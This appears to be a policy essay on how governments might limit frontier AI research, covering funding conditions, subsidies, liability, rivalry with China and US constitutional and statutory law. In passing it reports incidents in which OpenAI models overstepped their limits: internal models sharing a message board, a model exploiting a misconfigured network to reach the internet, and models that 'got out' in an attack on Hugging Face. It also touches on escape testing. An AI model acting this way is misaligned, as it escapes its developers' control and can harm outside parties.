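In October 2014 the Obama administration paused federal funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious, and asked privately funded scientists to stop voluntarily. The pause halted 21 projects, according to Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health, though the agency later made exceptions for ten of them. In December 2017 the government lifted the pause and began reviewing such experiments one by one before funding them.

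The administration could act quickly because it was the funder and needed no new law. It also had few projects to consider and knew where they were, since the scientists had described them in grant applications. The exceptions show that even with that information, it is hard to decide which work to halt. Some of the halted MERS work, for example, aimed to develop mice for testing treatments. No study has shown what the scientists would otherwise have done, using a comparison group like Furman and colleagues'.

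The conditions on recombinant DNA reached further into private research. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some feared creating a dangerous microbe. Scientists agreed on precautions at a conference at Asilomar, California, in 1975. The next year NIH made similar precautions a condition of its grants, banning some experiments and requiring more secure laboratories for riskier ones.

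The conditions came to cover all recombinant DNA research at any institution that received NIH money for such work, including privately funded projects. One scientist's violation could therefore endanger a whole university's grants, so universities had a strong reason to police their staff. NIH also punished individuals. Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, lost federal grants after he treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA in 1980 without the required approval.

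Even in the most successful of these cases, the funding condition directly bound only those who took NIH money. Many companies that took none agreed to follow the rules anyway, partly because they feared that Congress or local governments would otherwise impose stricter ones.

### What carries over to AI labs

A university biologist who lost federal money in 2001 had to find another donor or change subject, but a frontier lab could turn down every grant in the table above with little effect. Furman and colleagues expected scientists to resist funding conditions most when their field was "hot", when they had other sources of money and when they disagreed with the reason for the policy. Work on more capable AI clearly meets the first two conditions. The third is less certain, because many employees of AI companies signed the July letter. If a lab's own researchers want to do more safety work,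 a modest subsidy could help them persuade their managers.

Inducement should work better on researchers outside the labs, whose position is much more like the biologists'. The Alignment Project turned away more than nine in ten applicants, many of whom presumably could not do the work without a grant. Their findings can reach the labs, because people there read published research and the labs hire the people who write it. Outsiders usually can't study the newest unreleased model, so giving them more money would still leave some of the most urgent questions to the labs.

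Public funding also has to last long enough for people to build careers on it. In February 2026 the British government promised that a second round of the Alignment Project would open that summer. The AI Security Institute now says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants. A scientist who moved into alignment because of the first announcement would have reason to be more careful about relying on another.

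A stronger approach, modeled on the recombinant DNA rules, is to give an institution something it badly needs only if all of its research meets a condition. A frontier lab is more likely to need power and building permits than cash. The Institute for Progress proposed faster permits in exchange for security commitments, but a government could also ask for a minimum amount of safety research. A lab that already had enough sites could decline, just as companies without NIH grants could ignore the NIH rules.

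### Paying for work already planned

A subsidy changes research only if the lab does something it would not have done without the money. Suppose Congress offered the 14% tax credit only for safety research, and a lab had been spending a steady $100 million a year on that research. The lab would collect $7 million without changing anything. If it doubled its safety spending, it would collect $21 million, so the extra $100 million of research would bring in only $14 million more.

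Labs have commercial reasons to do much of this work anyway, because customers want models that follow instructions and don't leak their data. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million. In the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, Mia Glaese, a research vice president at the company, said that this support "complements our internal alignment work". If so, the gift added to outside research without changing OpenAI's own plans.

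The AI Biosecurity Lab is a public project that has attracted company resources on a larger scale. OpenAI and Anthropic promised it up to £200 million in credits for using their models. *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (Cabinet Office, 2026) puts the total backing at up to £300 million, so the companies may contribute twice as much as the government. However, the credits probably cost the companies less than their face value, and giving scientists access to existing models doesn't require the companies to study anything new. The partnership therefore influences what people use AI for more than how the companies develop it.

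Even a subsidy that goes straight to a lab's safety team can in effect pay for capability research. If CAISI gave an alignment team $30 million of compute, the company could move $30 million of its own compute from that team to capability research, leaving the team with no more than it had before.

A contract could guard against this by requiring the lab to maintain its own safety spending and paying only for spending above that level. OpenAI's Superalignment team had no such protection, because nobody outside the company could withhold payment when the promised compute did not arrive. The contract would need a reliable figure for how much safety work the lab was doing before, but a lab that expected the subsidy could cut that work first to make the later increase look larger. Anthropic's 6% covers only one week, which is too short for a baseline. CAISI would need at least several months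 of records from before anyone at the lab knew a subsidy was available.

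## The view that government should leave research choices to the labs

People can hold this view without believing that the labs' research is safe. In September 2026 David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down if they wanted to. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks objected to the relief from antitrust law and the government process for approving AI that the companies wanted along with a slowdown. He prefers "permissionless innovation", in which companies build without asking first and government deals with particular risks as they appear.

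Sacks and his allies mostly argue about the approval of finished models. Some of their objections apply more strongly to rules on research, because officials would have to judge the work before anyone had seen its results.

### What officials can know

A researcher choosing between two projects knows which similar experiments have failed and may see early results within days, while an official would get a summary later. Even experts inside a lab misjudge what will work. When OpenAI began training language models to reason, few people there thought it was worthwhile. If one agency had had to approve that project, it could have doubted the method and stopped it everywhere. Separate labs can each back an idea that the others consider a waste of chips.

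Officials would also struggle to define what they were regulating. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026), Ben Lorica of the technology newsletter Gradient Flow asks whether a ban on recursive self-improvement would cover a coding agent that improves a training pipeline, or one that runs experiments and picks the best results. He doubts that agencies can hire enough people who understand such systems. A related criticism in Lawfare is that many state and federal bills treat AI as a static technology and may define it in ways that miss the next generation of models.

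Events in June 2026 support these doubts. After the government restricted Anthropic's and OpenAI's new models, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a lab had to do to get approval.

The Carnegie Endowment (2025) accepts that the risks are uncertain but draws the opposite conclusion. It argues that reducing this uncertainty is one of the main tasks of regulation, perhaps the most important one for now. It also says that only five to ten American companies build frontier models. An agency could learn a good deal about so few companies. This argument supports inspection and reporting much more strongly than a ban on a training method.

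The labs' expertise is also uneven. They know far more than officials about which projects will make a model more capable, but they have repeatedly failed to foresee what their models would do. OpenAI, for example, did not foresee the message board that its models shared. In September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face attack, another of the company's internal models exploited a badly configured network and gained limited access to the internet, as Lorica recounts.

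Lorica objects mainly to officials choosing what labs research, and is fairly comfortable with officials examining that research. Although he thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely, he would give independent evaluators access to internal models and require labs to report serious incidents. He also finds short delays for safety testing reasonable. He is less convinced by making labs release a model for three to nine months before they use it for research, because ordinary customers may not discover what the model would do with access to a lab's training systems.

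### Punishing critics

Turner Loesel, an analyst at the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that any power of approval becomes political leverage. His example in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026) is China's algorithm registry. China began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms in 2022 and extended its rules to public AI services in 2023. Regulators then turned the registry into a licensing system by withholding approval until a model satisfied them on both safety and "core socialist values".

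Loesel thinks an American version could develop the same way. Officials might first ask a lab to show that its model won't help build a cyberweapon. A later administration might ask the lab to "explain why your model disagrees with federal policy on X".

Power over research would be easier to abuse than power over releases. The public notices when a popular model disappears, as Fable 5 did, but might never hear that an official had refused permission for an experiment on technical grounds. A lab with hundreds of projects would need that official's goodwill all year. The danger is real in the United States, where a federal judge found in August 2026 that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, although an appeals court rejected a similar claim in September.

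But the government took those measures against Anthropic under procurement law, without any power over research, so refusing to create a research regulator would leave officials with all the tools they used in 2026. Amodei argued in an August post archived by The Code that people who fear regulation underestimate how far "objective and fair institutional processes" can spread power. He compared these processes to courts, which can feel elitist but protect vulnerable people better than mob justice does.

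One way to make a process fairer is to narrow what officials may do, as Anthropic tried to do in a draft bill that leaked in October. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

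*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates were furious about the bill and that Anthropic said it would revise it. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) says the bill would arguably make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is today.

The word "imminent" would matter even more for research. A new training method might be dangerous because of the model it makes possible two generations later, and no official could call that danger imminent. A test strict enough to protect labs from political punishment would therefore exempt most research. Fixed rules avoid some of this conflict. If every lab has to wait 60 days before using a much more capable model for research, an official has less room to single out a critic than under case-by-case approval. Someone still has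 to decide which models are capable enough to be covered.

### Rules that shut out rivals

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Large companies may, for example, support expensive requirements because smaller competitors can't afford them. Sacks accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. By March 2026 he was arguing that even if the company sincerely believed in its proposals, requiring permission from Washington would create "moats that new entrants will not be able to overcome" (quoted by MRC Free Speech America, 2026).

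Sacks repeated the charge when Amodei published his outline for legislation on 30 November. In a post quoted in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), he wrote that risk assessments and the other requirements "are fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

Fixed costs support his argument because they take a larger share of a small company's revenue. Suppose compliance costs $10 million a year. Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August 2026, so it would spend about 0.015% of its revenue on compliance. A start-up with annual revenue of $20 million would spend half of its revenue.

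Whether the start-up has to pay depends on the law's compute threshold. Anthropic's October draft treated a model as frontier if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations. Sacks said then that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Leading models now take roughly 10²⁷ operations to train, 100 times the proposed threshold, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold will cover more small companies every year.

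Amodei answers that Anthropic tries to write rules that slow frontier companies and favour smaller ones. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'* that many of the rules the company has supported exempt developers below a certain revenue or training budget. California's heavier duties, for instance, begin at $500 million in revenue. Congress could meet much of Sacks's objection by adding a similar revenue threshold or raising the compute threshold. Either change would sacrifice some safety, because people can download small models and strip out their safeguards.

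The capture argument is weaker against limits on research than against paperwork. Competing at the frontier already requires spending hundreds of millions of dollars or more on a model, so a $10 million audit would not keep a company out. A waiting period or a cap on research compute would hold back the leaders most, and a newcomer below the threshold could use the time to catch up.

Sacks has a better argument against limits that the leading labs agree on among themselves. With such limits, the labs could keep their market positions while spending less on competing with one another, and customers would get worse products. He told the labs to stop pretending that antitrust law had to be suspended "so you can form a cartel".

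Each side also questions the other's motives. Semafor's technology editor concluded in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) that Anthropic's leaders were not faking their concern. *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), from the watchdog group Revolving Door Project, accuses Sacks, who has extensive AI investments, of steering policy to benefit the industry. Neither point settles much, because a sincere person can still propose a rule that excludes rivals, and an investor can be right to say that it does.

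The leaked bill is better evidence. It would have overridden some state laws and let labs pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. Lorica compares this to banks paying the agencies that rated their securities before the financial crisis, which led to top grades for many bad mortgage securities. Hashim thinks the bill looks like a win for Anthropic's business interests. If so, the company was using its influence to get weak rules for itself, which is also capture, but leaving research to the labs would not fix it.

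### Losing the lead to China

In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, the first Chinese model to top Frontend Code Arena, which ranks how well models build the visible parts of websites. According to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests, at roughly 40% lower cost. Sacks blamed American policy, including bans on new data centres and the push for officials to approve models before release, and wrote, "This is how you lose the AI race."

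The risk consultancy RANE had similarly said that the June restrictions threatened to slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad. Sacks expects an AI regulator to create long queues for approval, while China "will not adopt the same constraints".

Kimi K3 also scored at or near the frontier on other tests, and placed above Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a broader ranking of text answers. But these results compare released models, so they are weaker evidence about the internal models that matter most for research. VandeHei and Allen report that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be safely released. Unless Moonshot also had a much stronger unreleased model, public rankings understated the American lead.

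Estimates of American labs' overall lead over China are vague. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei thinks the lead is large enough for reasonable precautions. Lifland says it is nowhere near the many years of slowdown he considers necessary. Both could be right if, for example, the lead is six months. Lifland estimates that Amodei's proposed wait would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. If Chinese labs kept up their pace, that delay would shrink the lead to between 1 and 2.5 months, and a longer wait could eliminate it.

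But Chinese labs might not keep up their pace, because some of their progress may come from American work. They can train on the answers of American models, read published methods or steal weights. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would have labs secure their whole development environment and report attempts to copy their models. Sacks calls the accusations of intellectual property theft unproven. He also points out that American companies benefit from Chinese work, since the start-ups Thinking Machines and Cursor have built on Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.5, according to ChinaTechNews' *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026).

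A Chinese lab that only copied American models could catch up during an American slowdown but could not overtake. The risk of slowing down therefore depends on how much Chinese labs can do by themselves. Kimi K3 outperformed the models it would have had to copy, which suggests these labs can do a fair amount. Better security is a more certain gain, because it protects the American lead without slowing American research.

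Kahn replies to Sacks that China already regulates AI and that its rules on labelling AI-generated content are stricter than America's. This is true but irrelevant to research, because a labelling rule takes up almost none of a lab's research time and China's security assessments don't apply to models that a company keeps internal.

A more serious reply is that the two governments could agree on limits. Amodei wants the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls, and he praised the White House for steps toward a hotline on AI incidents. Lifland favours a pause, partly to show China before any talks that the United States is serious. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the race. Sacks can fairly answer that a hotline limits nobody's research and that a pause is a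 concession made before China has promised anything. But his prediction that China won't accept constraints is a reason to make American limits conditional on Chinese ones, not to rule limits out.

Within the United States, the same worry about less careful competitors is an argument for regulation. If a cautious lab slows down alone, a reckless one may take the lead. A federal law would bind both, and Amodei argues that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law".

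### Laws on use, voluntary standards and liability

Most people who hold this view still want some rules. Lorica, for example, would normally rely on existing laws about what people do with AI in particular industries. A medical device regulator would then check an AI tool for diagnosing cancer, but not how the lab trained the underlying model.

For frontier models, Loesel wants voluntary testing by CAISI. He supports a suggestion by policy analysts Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier that labs share models with materially new capabilities a few weeks before release. Sacks trusts the companies more. He told CBS News that fear of AI was "becoming a panic", and the network summarised his position in its headline, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

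Labs do sometimes restrain themselves, even when it delays their work. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks, and in August some of its largest training runs were still on hold, according to Kahn. It paused some training again after the September incident. No law required either pause, and both affected research directly. But OpenAI acted after its models had already got out, and it alone decided when to resume.

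Liability is meant to supply the missing incentive to prevent harm by making companies pay for the harm they cause, while leaving the choice of methods to them. Constantin reports that from 9 December 2026, EU law will treat standalone software as a product subject to strict liability. An injured person will have to show that a defect caused the harm, but not that the company was careless.

### Would liability change research?

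Liability mainly uses the third of the four routes to a research decision, making some choices more expensive without banning them or needing the lab's agreement. Suppose a lab estimates a 1% chance that a model will cause $10 billion in damage for which it would have to pay, an expected cost of $100 million. If safety research could reduce the chance to 0.2%, the expected cost would fall to $20 million, so the lab should be willing to spend up to $80 million on that research.

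Lawsuits also provide information by forcing companies to hand over internal documents, but only after the harm has occurred. If labs needed insurance, insurers could attach conditions to coverage, much as a government attaches conditions to a contract.

The incentive is strongest for ordinary, traceable harms, such as a model that leaks a customer's data. Liability could well lead labs to spend more on research that prevents them. It works less well for the dangers that worry supporters of direct limits, because a company can't pay more than it has. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026. If one of its models caused $5 trillion in damage, the company's entire value would cover less than a fifth of it, so the company has too little financial reason to prevent a disaster of that size.

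Courts would also have trouble connecting a harm to a research decision. Lorica asks how to separate a fault in a model from a mistake by the company using it. Tracing the fault to an experiment that an AI agent ran two models earlier would be even harder. Product liability generally applies only to products that someone has supplied, so it would not cover a model that a lab keeps for its own research. Hugging Face could perhaps have sued OpenAI for negligence over the July attack, but nobody has a claim until an internal model harms someone outside the lab.

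Liability might even make some research worse. Like the threat of trouble with officials, it gives a lab a reason to keep its strongest model in-house. The lab's lawyers might also discourage staff from studying a danger in detail, because a written warning that managers ignored would help a plaintiff's case.

Mowshowitz calls liability vital but thinks the incentives don't line up well enough for it to work alone. Amodei also wants liability and regulation together, with companies paying when they fail to take reasonable care. One of Sacks's objections in September was that an approval process would replace product liability. Amodei's plan answers this objection, because a lab could follow every safety rule and still lose in court.

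Insurance could help by making a lab pay for risk before anyone is hurt, but insurers have little historical data for setting a price. Lorica suggests that independent testing could help them. To price the risk of a lab's research as well as its products, insurers would need to know how the lab uses its unreleased models. A lab that is free to withhold this information would share it only if it strongly wanted the insurance.

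## What US law allows a government to do about research itself

People who want to limit research directly and people who would leave it to the labs disagree partly about what the law allows. Sanders and Casar's bill rests on the premise that Congress can require a lab to get permission before it trains a large model. A lab could reply that this would be licensing speech, because its researchers work by writing code and studying text. If an official acted without a new law, the lab could also argue that Congress never gave that official the power.

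In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) test two policies against both objections: government approval for AI models, and classifying AI research as secret, as the United States does with nuclear weapons research. They consider both policies sound, but expect courts to be much more hostile to classifying research.

### Is code speech?

The First Amendment forbids the government from abridging "the freedom of speech". Courts began to apply it to software in the 1990s, when the United States controlled encryption programs as if they were weapons. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish a paper about it along with its source code, the human-readable version of the program. The State Department required an export licence and refused to give him one.

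Bernstein sued, and in June 1995 the department conceded that its rules did not cover the paper. The next year a federal district court held that source code was speech and that the licensing rules were a prior restraint, a legal bar on speech before it takes place. The government moved encryption to the Commerce Department's export rules, but in 1997 the court struck those down too, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Federal appeals court strikes down encryption policy*. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), two of three Ninth Circuit judges agreed with the district court, reasoning that cryptographers express ideas in source code much as mathematicians do in equations.

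Less than five months later, on 30 September 1999, the Ninth Circuit withdrew that opinion so that a larger group of its judges could rehear the case, but they never did. The government loosened its encryption rules in 2000. Bernstein challenged the new rules too, and in 2003 the district court dismissed his suit because the government was not threatening to enforce them against him. Judges and lawyers still use the panel's reasoning, but no court has to follow it.

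Decisions from two other appeals courts do count as precedent in their regions. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that code shared between programmers can be speech, but said that instructions to a computer are never speech. The court upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because Congress had aimed the law at what the program did.

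The newest decision, the Third Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), is narrower. It concerned files for 3D-printing guns. The judges held that anyone claiming protection for code must show that the restricted use of the code expresses ideas. Courts should consider the type of code, who is communicating with whom, for what purpose, and what the code communicates. The judges noted that robbing a bank may be an excellent way to teach bank robbery, but nobody has a free-speech right to do it. They did not decide whether the gun files were speech, because the company had not explained what the files did.

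Whether code in an AI lab is protected probably depends on what people do with it. A researcher who explains a training program to colleagues or posts it online has a good claim to protection in any of these courts. The claim is probably weaker if the researcher runs the same program on 10,000 chips, because the instructions then go to a computer rather than to people.

### Weights and answers

Model weights have a weaker claim to First Amendment protection than source code. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, points out that even a skilled engineer can't understand a model by reading its weights. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that weights are produced by training, not written by a person. Rozenshtein allows for exceptions. For example, someone might publish weights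 to protest AI regulation, and users may have some right to run a model.

Mark and Scher also think weights are probably unprotected, and compare them to object code, which they say the Ninth Circuit declined to protect. But the panel expressed no opinion on object code because it had no evidence about how people used it to communicate, and *Corley* treated object code as potential speech between programmers.

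Lawyers disagree more about whether the First Amendment protects a model's answers. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) argues that the public has a right to information whether or not a person wrote it. Salib, a law professor, compares models to loudspeakers. Regulating loudspeakers burdens speech, but courts apply a less demanding test to it than to regulating what people say. *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (Lyons, 2026) reports that the first court to face the question said it was "not prepared" to call a language model's output speech, and that the case settled.

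Paradis (2024) sees serious free-speech problems in laws that target language models. He relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated social media companies' choices about what to display as editorial judgment. A lab could argue it makes similar choices when it trains a model to refuse some requests or avoid certain opinions. That argument would be stronger for much of post-training than for a decision to make the model ten times larger.

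### Running an experiment and publishing it

American biologists need government clearance to work with anthrax, but not to write about it. This distinction is harder to apply to AI because researchers do their experiments in code and may be studying text.

The closest precedent comes from computer security. Matthew Green, a computer science professor, and another plaintiff challenged a copyright law that bans breaking digital locks, which security researchers sometimes need to do. They argued that the ban was too broad and worked as a prior restraint, as the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Matthew Green v. DOJ* (2024) recounts. The D.C. Circuit rejected that challenge. At an earlier stage, the court had acknowledged that the law might make it harder to express things in code, but said the law did not target such expression. A government can therefore make some research harder,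 or even impossible, without restricting speech in the constitutional sense.

This works only if officials object to the experiment itself rather than to what it might find. A ban on training runs above a certain size would apply whatever the lab hoped to learn, but a ban on experiments that measure whether models favour one political party would be an attempt to suppress the findings. Courts also distrust burdens that fall on a few speakers. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on paper and ink that fell mainly on a few large newspapers. A compute limit for all large training runs would therefore be legally safer than one written for two or three companies that make chatbots.

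### Why a secrecy order is harder to defend than a licence

The Supreme Court has treated prior restraints as presumptively unconstitutional since *Near v. Minnesota* in 1931. In 1971 it refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people". Mark and Scher treat his phrase as the test that an order to keep AI research secret would have to pass.

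A licensing system can also be a prior restraint if the licensed activity is speech, but courts will accept one that limits officials' discretion. The main precedent is a 1965 case about film censors. Mark and Scher draw four requirements from this line of cases: clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a court, and a rule that the government must justify a refusal. They add that a law should specify when in a model's development a lab becomes entitled to a decision. Lutnick's June 2026 directive to Anthropic would have had difficulty meeting the first requirement because he published no standards.

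A licence is also easier to defend because officials can often decide whether to grant it without judging what anyone wants to say. They might check whether a lab has secured its weights, or whether a model tries to escape from a test environment. To classify a discovery, an official has to judge its content and restrict who may read it.

| Kind of rule | Example | What the government would have to show |
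|---|---|---|
| Limit on conduct that isn't speech | A cap on training compute, if courts treat training as conduct | A rational link to a legitimate purpose |
| Limit on speech, whatever its content | A delay before any large model's release, if its answers are speech | A substantial link to an important purpose (intermediate scrutiny) |
| Limit on speech because of its content | A ban on models that explain how to make bioweapons | A compelling purpose and a closely fitted rule (strict scrutiny) |
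| Order not to publish particular findings | Classification of a training method | Direct, immediate and irreparable damage |

Laws usually fail strict scrutiny, but not always. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government forbid a charity from teaching peaceful conflict resolution to two designated terrorist groups. The government did not have to prove that either group was about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher think the same reasoning could support limits on models that help people make biological weapons. They are less confident that it could support limits aimed at loss of control, a risk some judges may find too speculative.

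### A training permit under an old statute

A rule that satisfies the First Amendment still needs a legal basis. Under the major questions doctrine, a federal agency that claims power over a matter of great economic or political importance must point to clear permission from Congress. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court used the doctrine to hold that the Environmental Protection Agency's general power to set emission standards did not let it push the country's power plants away from coal. Two years later, the Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws.

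A president might try to require training permits without a new law by invoking the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. During a declared emergency over a foreign threat, the act lets the president "regulate" many dealings in property in which a foreigner has an interest, which might seem to cover a lab with foreign investors. But in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against President Trump, who had relied on the same word to justify worldwide tariffs.

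Three of the six justices in the majority applied the major questions doctrine and wrote that it has no exception for emergency laws. They also held against Trump the fact that no president had used the act for tariffs in half a century. No president has used it to license domestic AI training either. The other three thought the ordinary meaning of the act's words was enough to decide the case. A training permit could fail under either approach. The act also exempts "informational materials", and a lab would argue that this includes its models.

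Mark and Scher think the Defense Production Act is no better a basis, because Congress wrote it to increase supplies for national defence, not to restrict them. The federal AI testing centre, formerly CAISI, is part of a standards institute whose founding law lets it set voluntary standards but not punish anyone for ignoring them.

The doctrine is less of an obstacle to a small order. If Commerce tells one company not to send one model to one country, it does not claim power over a whole industry, whereas requiring a permit for every large training run in the United States plainly would. The doctrine limits agencies rather than legislatures, so Congress or a state could create the permit by passing a clear law. Congress would not have to list every measure the agency might take.

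Even then, the agency could be slow. The White House can take up to 90 days to review a major proposed rule. The public then usually has 30 to 60 days to comment, and the White House can take another 90 days to review the final version. Together, these steps can take 210 to 240 days, not counting the time needed to write the rule. If the agency wants to collect information from ten or more companies, Mark and Scher's timetable adds about 208 days for preparation and 60 for review, though some of this could overlap.

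An agency can skip public comment in an emergency or on some military and foreign affairs matters, and Congress can exempt it from the other steps. Mark and Scher recommend broad exemptions because AI changes so quickly. But exemptions would also make it harder for a lab to find out what officials are planning and object before a rule takes effect.

### Two laws that already reach private research

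The Atomic Energy Act controls nuclear research by requiring licences for reactors and nuclear materials and by making some information secret. This information, called Restricted Data, covers the design, manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium, and the use of that material to produce energy. New information in these fields is secret from the moment it is created, whoever produced it, unless the government has declassified it.

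The main court test of that secrecy came in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. A federal judge in Wisconsin blocked it, although he doubted that readers could build a bomb from it. About six months later, a newspaper published a letter containing much of the same information, and the government dropped the case before any appeals court ruled on the judge's decision. Prosecutions might have led to more rulings, but Mark and Scher note that officials often avoid trials over leaks because the evidence could reveal more secrets.

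The Atomic Energy Act cannot cover AI research in general without an amendment, because Restricted Data has to concern nuclear weapons, material or energy. But a lab that tested whether its model could design a warhead might create Restricted Data if the model succeeded. The method used to train the model would still fall outside the definition.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which authorises the patent office's secrecy orders, can already cover AI because it applies to inventions in every field. A defence agency decides whether an order is needed. The order lasts up to a year, but the government can renew it repeatedly. An inventor who deliberately violates the order can go to prison for up to two years. Inventors who comply can claim compensation.

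A lab can avoid such an order by keeping a training method as a trade secret. If it does seek a patent, the usual order forbids disclosing the invention to anyone who does not already know about it, but does not stop those who do from using it. The lab's existing team could therefore continue the research, but would need permission to tell a new colleague how the method worked.

### A 90-day waiting period

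If Congress forbade labs to use a significantly more capable model to develop other models for the first 90 days after training it, the major questions doctrine would hardly matter, because Congress itself would have made the rule. A lab challenging the rule would have to rely mainly on the First Amendment. The government would answer that it was limiting what the lab did with a tool, and that researchers could still publish papers, discuss the new model and work with older ones.

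The lab's best reply would be that the rule depends on the subject of a conversation, since an engineer could ask the new model about billing code but not about training code. That looks like a limit on content, and the engineer could claim a right to read the answer. Congress could avoid much of this problem by regulating actions, such as letting the model launch experiments, edit training code or generate training data. But engineers could then get around the rule by asking the model for advice and typing in the code themselves.

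Courts would probably uphold a fixed waiting period written as a limit on actions. They have often upheld limits on what software does, even when they accepted that code can be speech, and this limit would end on a known date. Letting an agency extend the wait, as Amodei wants, would be legally riskier because a long extension works like a refused licence. Congress could reduce that risk by specifying the grounds for an extension, a deadline for the decision and a right of appeal.

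Enforcement could raise a separate dispute because officials would need the lab to report when it finished training and how it used the model. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, warn that laws forcing AI companies to disclose information may violate the First Amendment. A requirement to report dates and uses confidentially should be easier to defend than a requirement to publish opinions about a model's dangers.

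The 1977 emergency law probably doesn't give a president the authority to impose the same 90-day wait on every lab, even if the order avoided restricting speech.

### An order classifying a training method

If a lab discovered a method that lets AI models improve their successors much faster, existing law would give an official little legal basis for ordering everyone who knew the method to keep it secret. The presidential order on classified information applies only to information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced by or for it. The order could cover a method that a lab develops under a Pentagon contract, but not one that it develops with its own money.

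Congress could create an AI version of Restricted Data, but the government would still have to meet the test for prior restraints. A training method could cause damage only after somebody obtained the chips, trained a model, and lost control of it or used it as a weapon. The hydrogen bomb article was also several steps away from an explosion, but the bomb's destructive power was already well known. Mark and Scher wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated comparable destruction by AI. The government could now cite the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, but a break-in at one company falls far short of irreparable damage to the nation.

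The lab might not sue, because it would probably want to keep such a valuable method from its competitors anyway. A challenge is more likely to come from an employee who wants to warn the public, or from a university researcher who finds the same method independently. An order to one lab would not bind that researcher, but a law making the method secret from the moment of discovery would.

Officials can secure secrecy more safely by making it a condition of a job or contract. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced a former CIA officer's promise to submit his writing for review and let the government take the profits from a book he had published without permission. A lab that accepted classified work could make similar promises about that work, but it could also refuse the work.

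Classification would do less than the waiting period to slow the research. The lab that found the method could keep using it, as long as the staff involved had permission to know about it. The order would mainly keep the method from other labs and from outside researchers who might have found out why it was dangerous.

### The missing rulings

The Supreme Court may soon take up lawyers' largest disagreement about code, which concerns when the First Amendment covers it. In its petition, Defense Distributed (2026) asks the Court to decide whether code is covered if it communicates something "without more", or only if it also shows other signs of expression. New Jersey declined to respond until the Court asked it to, then filed its opposition on 25 November, according to the Supreme Court's docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026). The justices have not yet said whether they will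 hear the case.

If courts adopted the Third Circuit's test, a lab challenging a research rule would first have to show that the rule restricted the expression of ideas. Under the Sixth Circuit's view, the lab's source code would already count as speech, and the government would have to justify any rule that burdened it. The government could still win, as it did in *Corley*.

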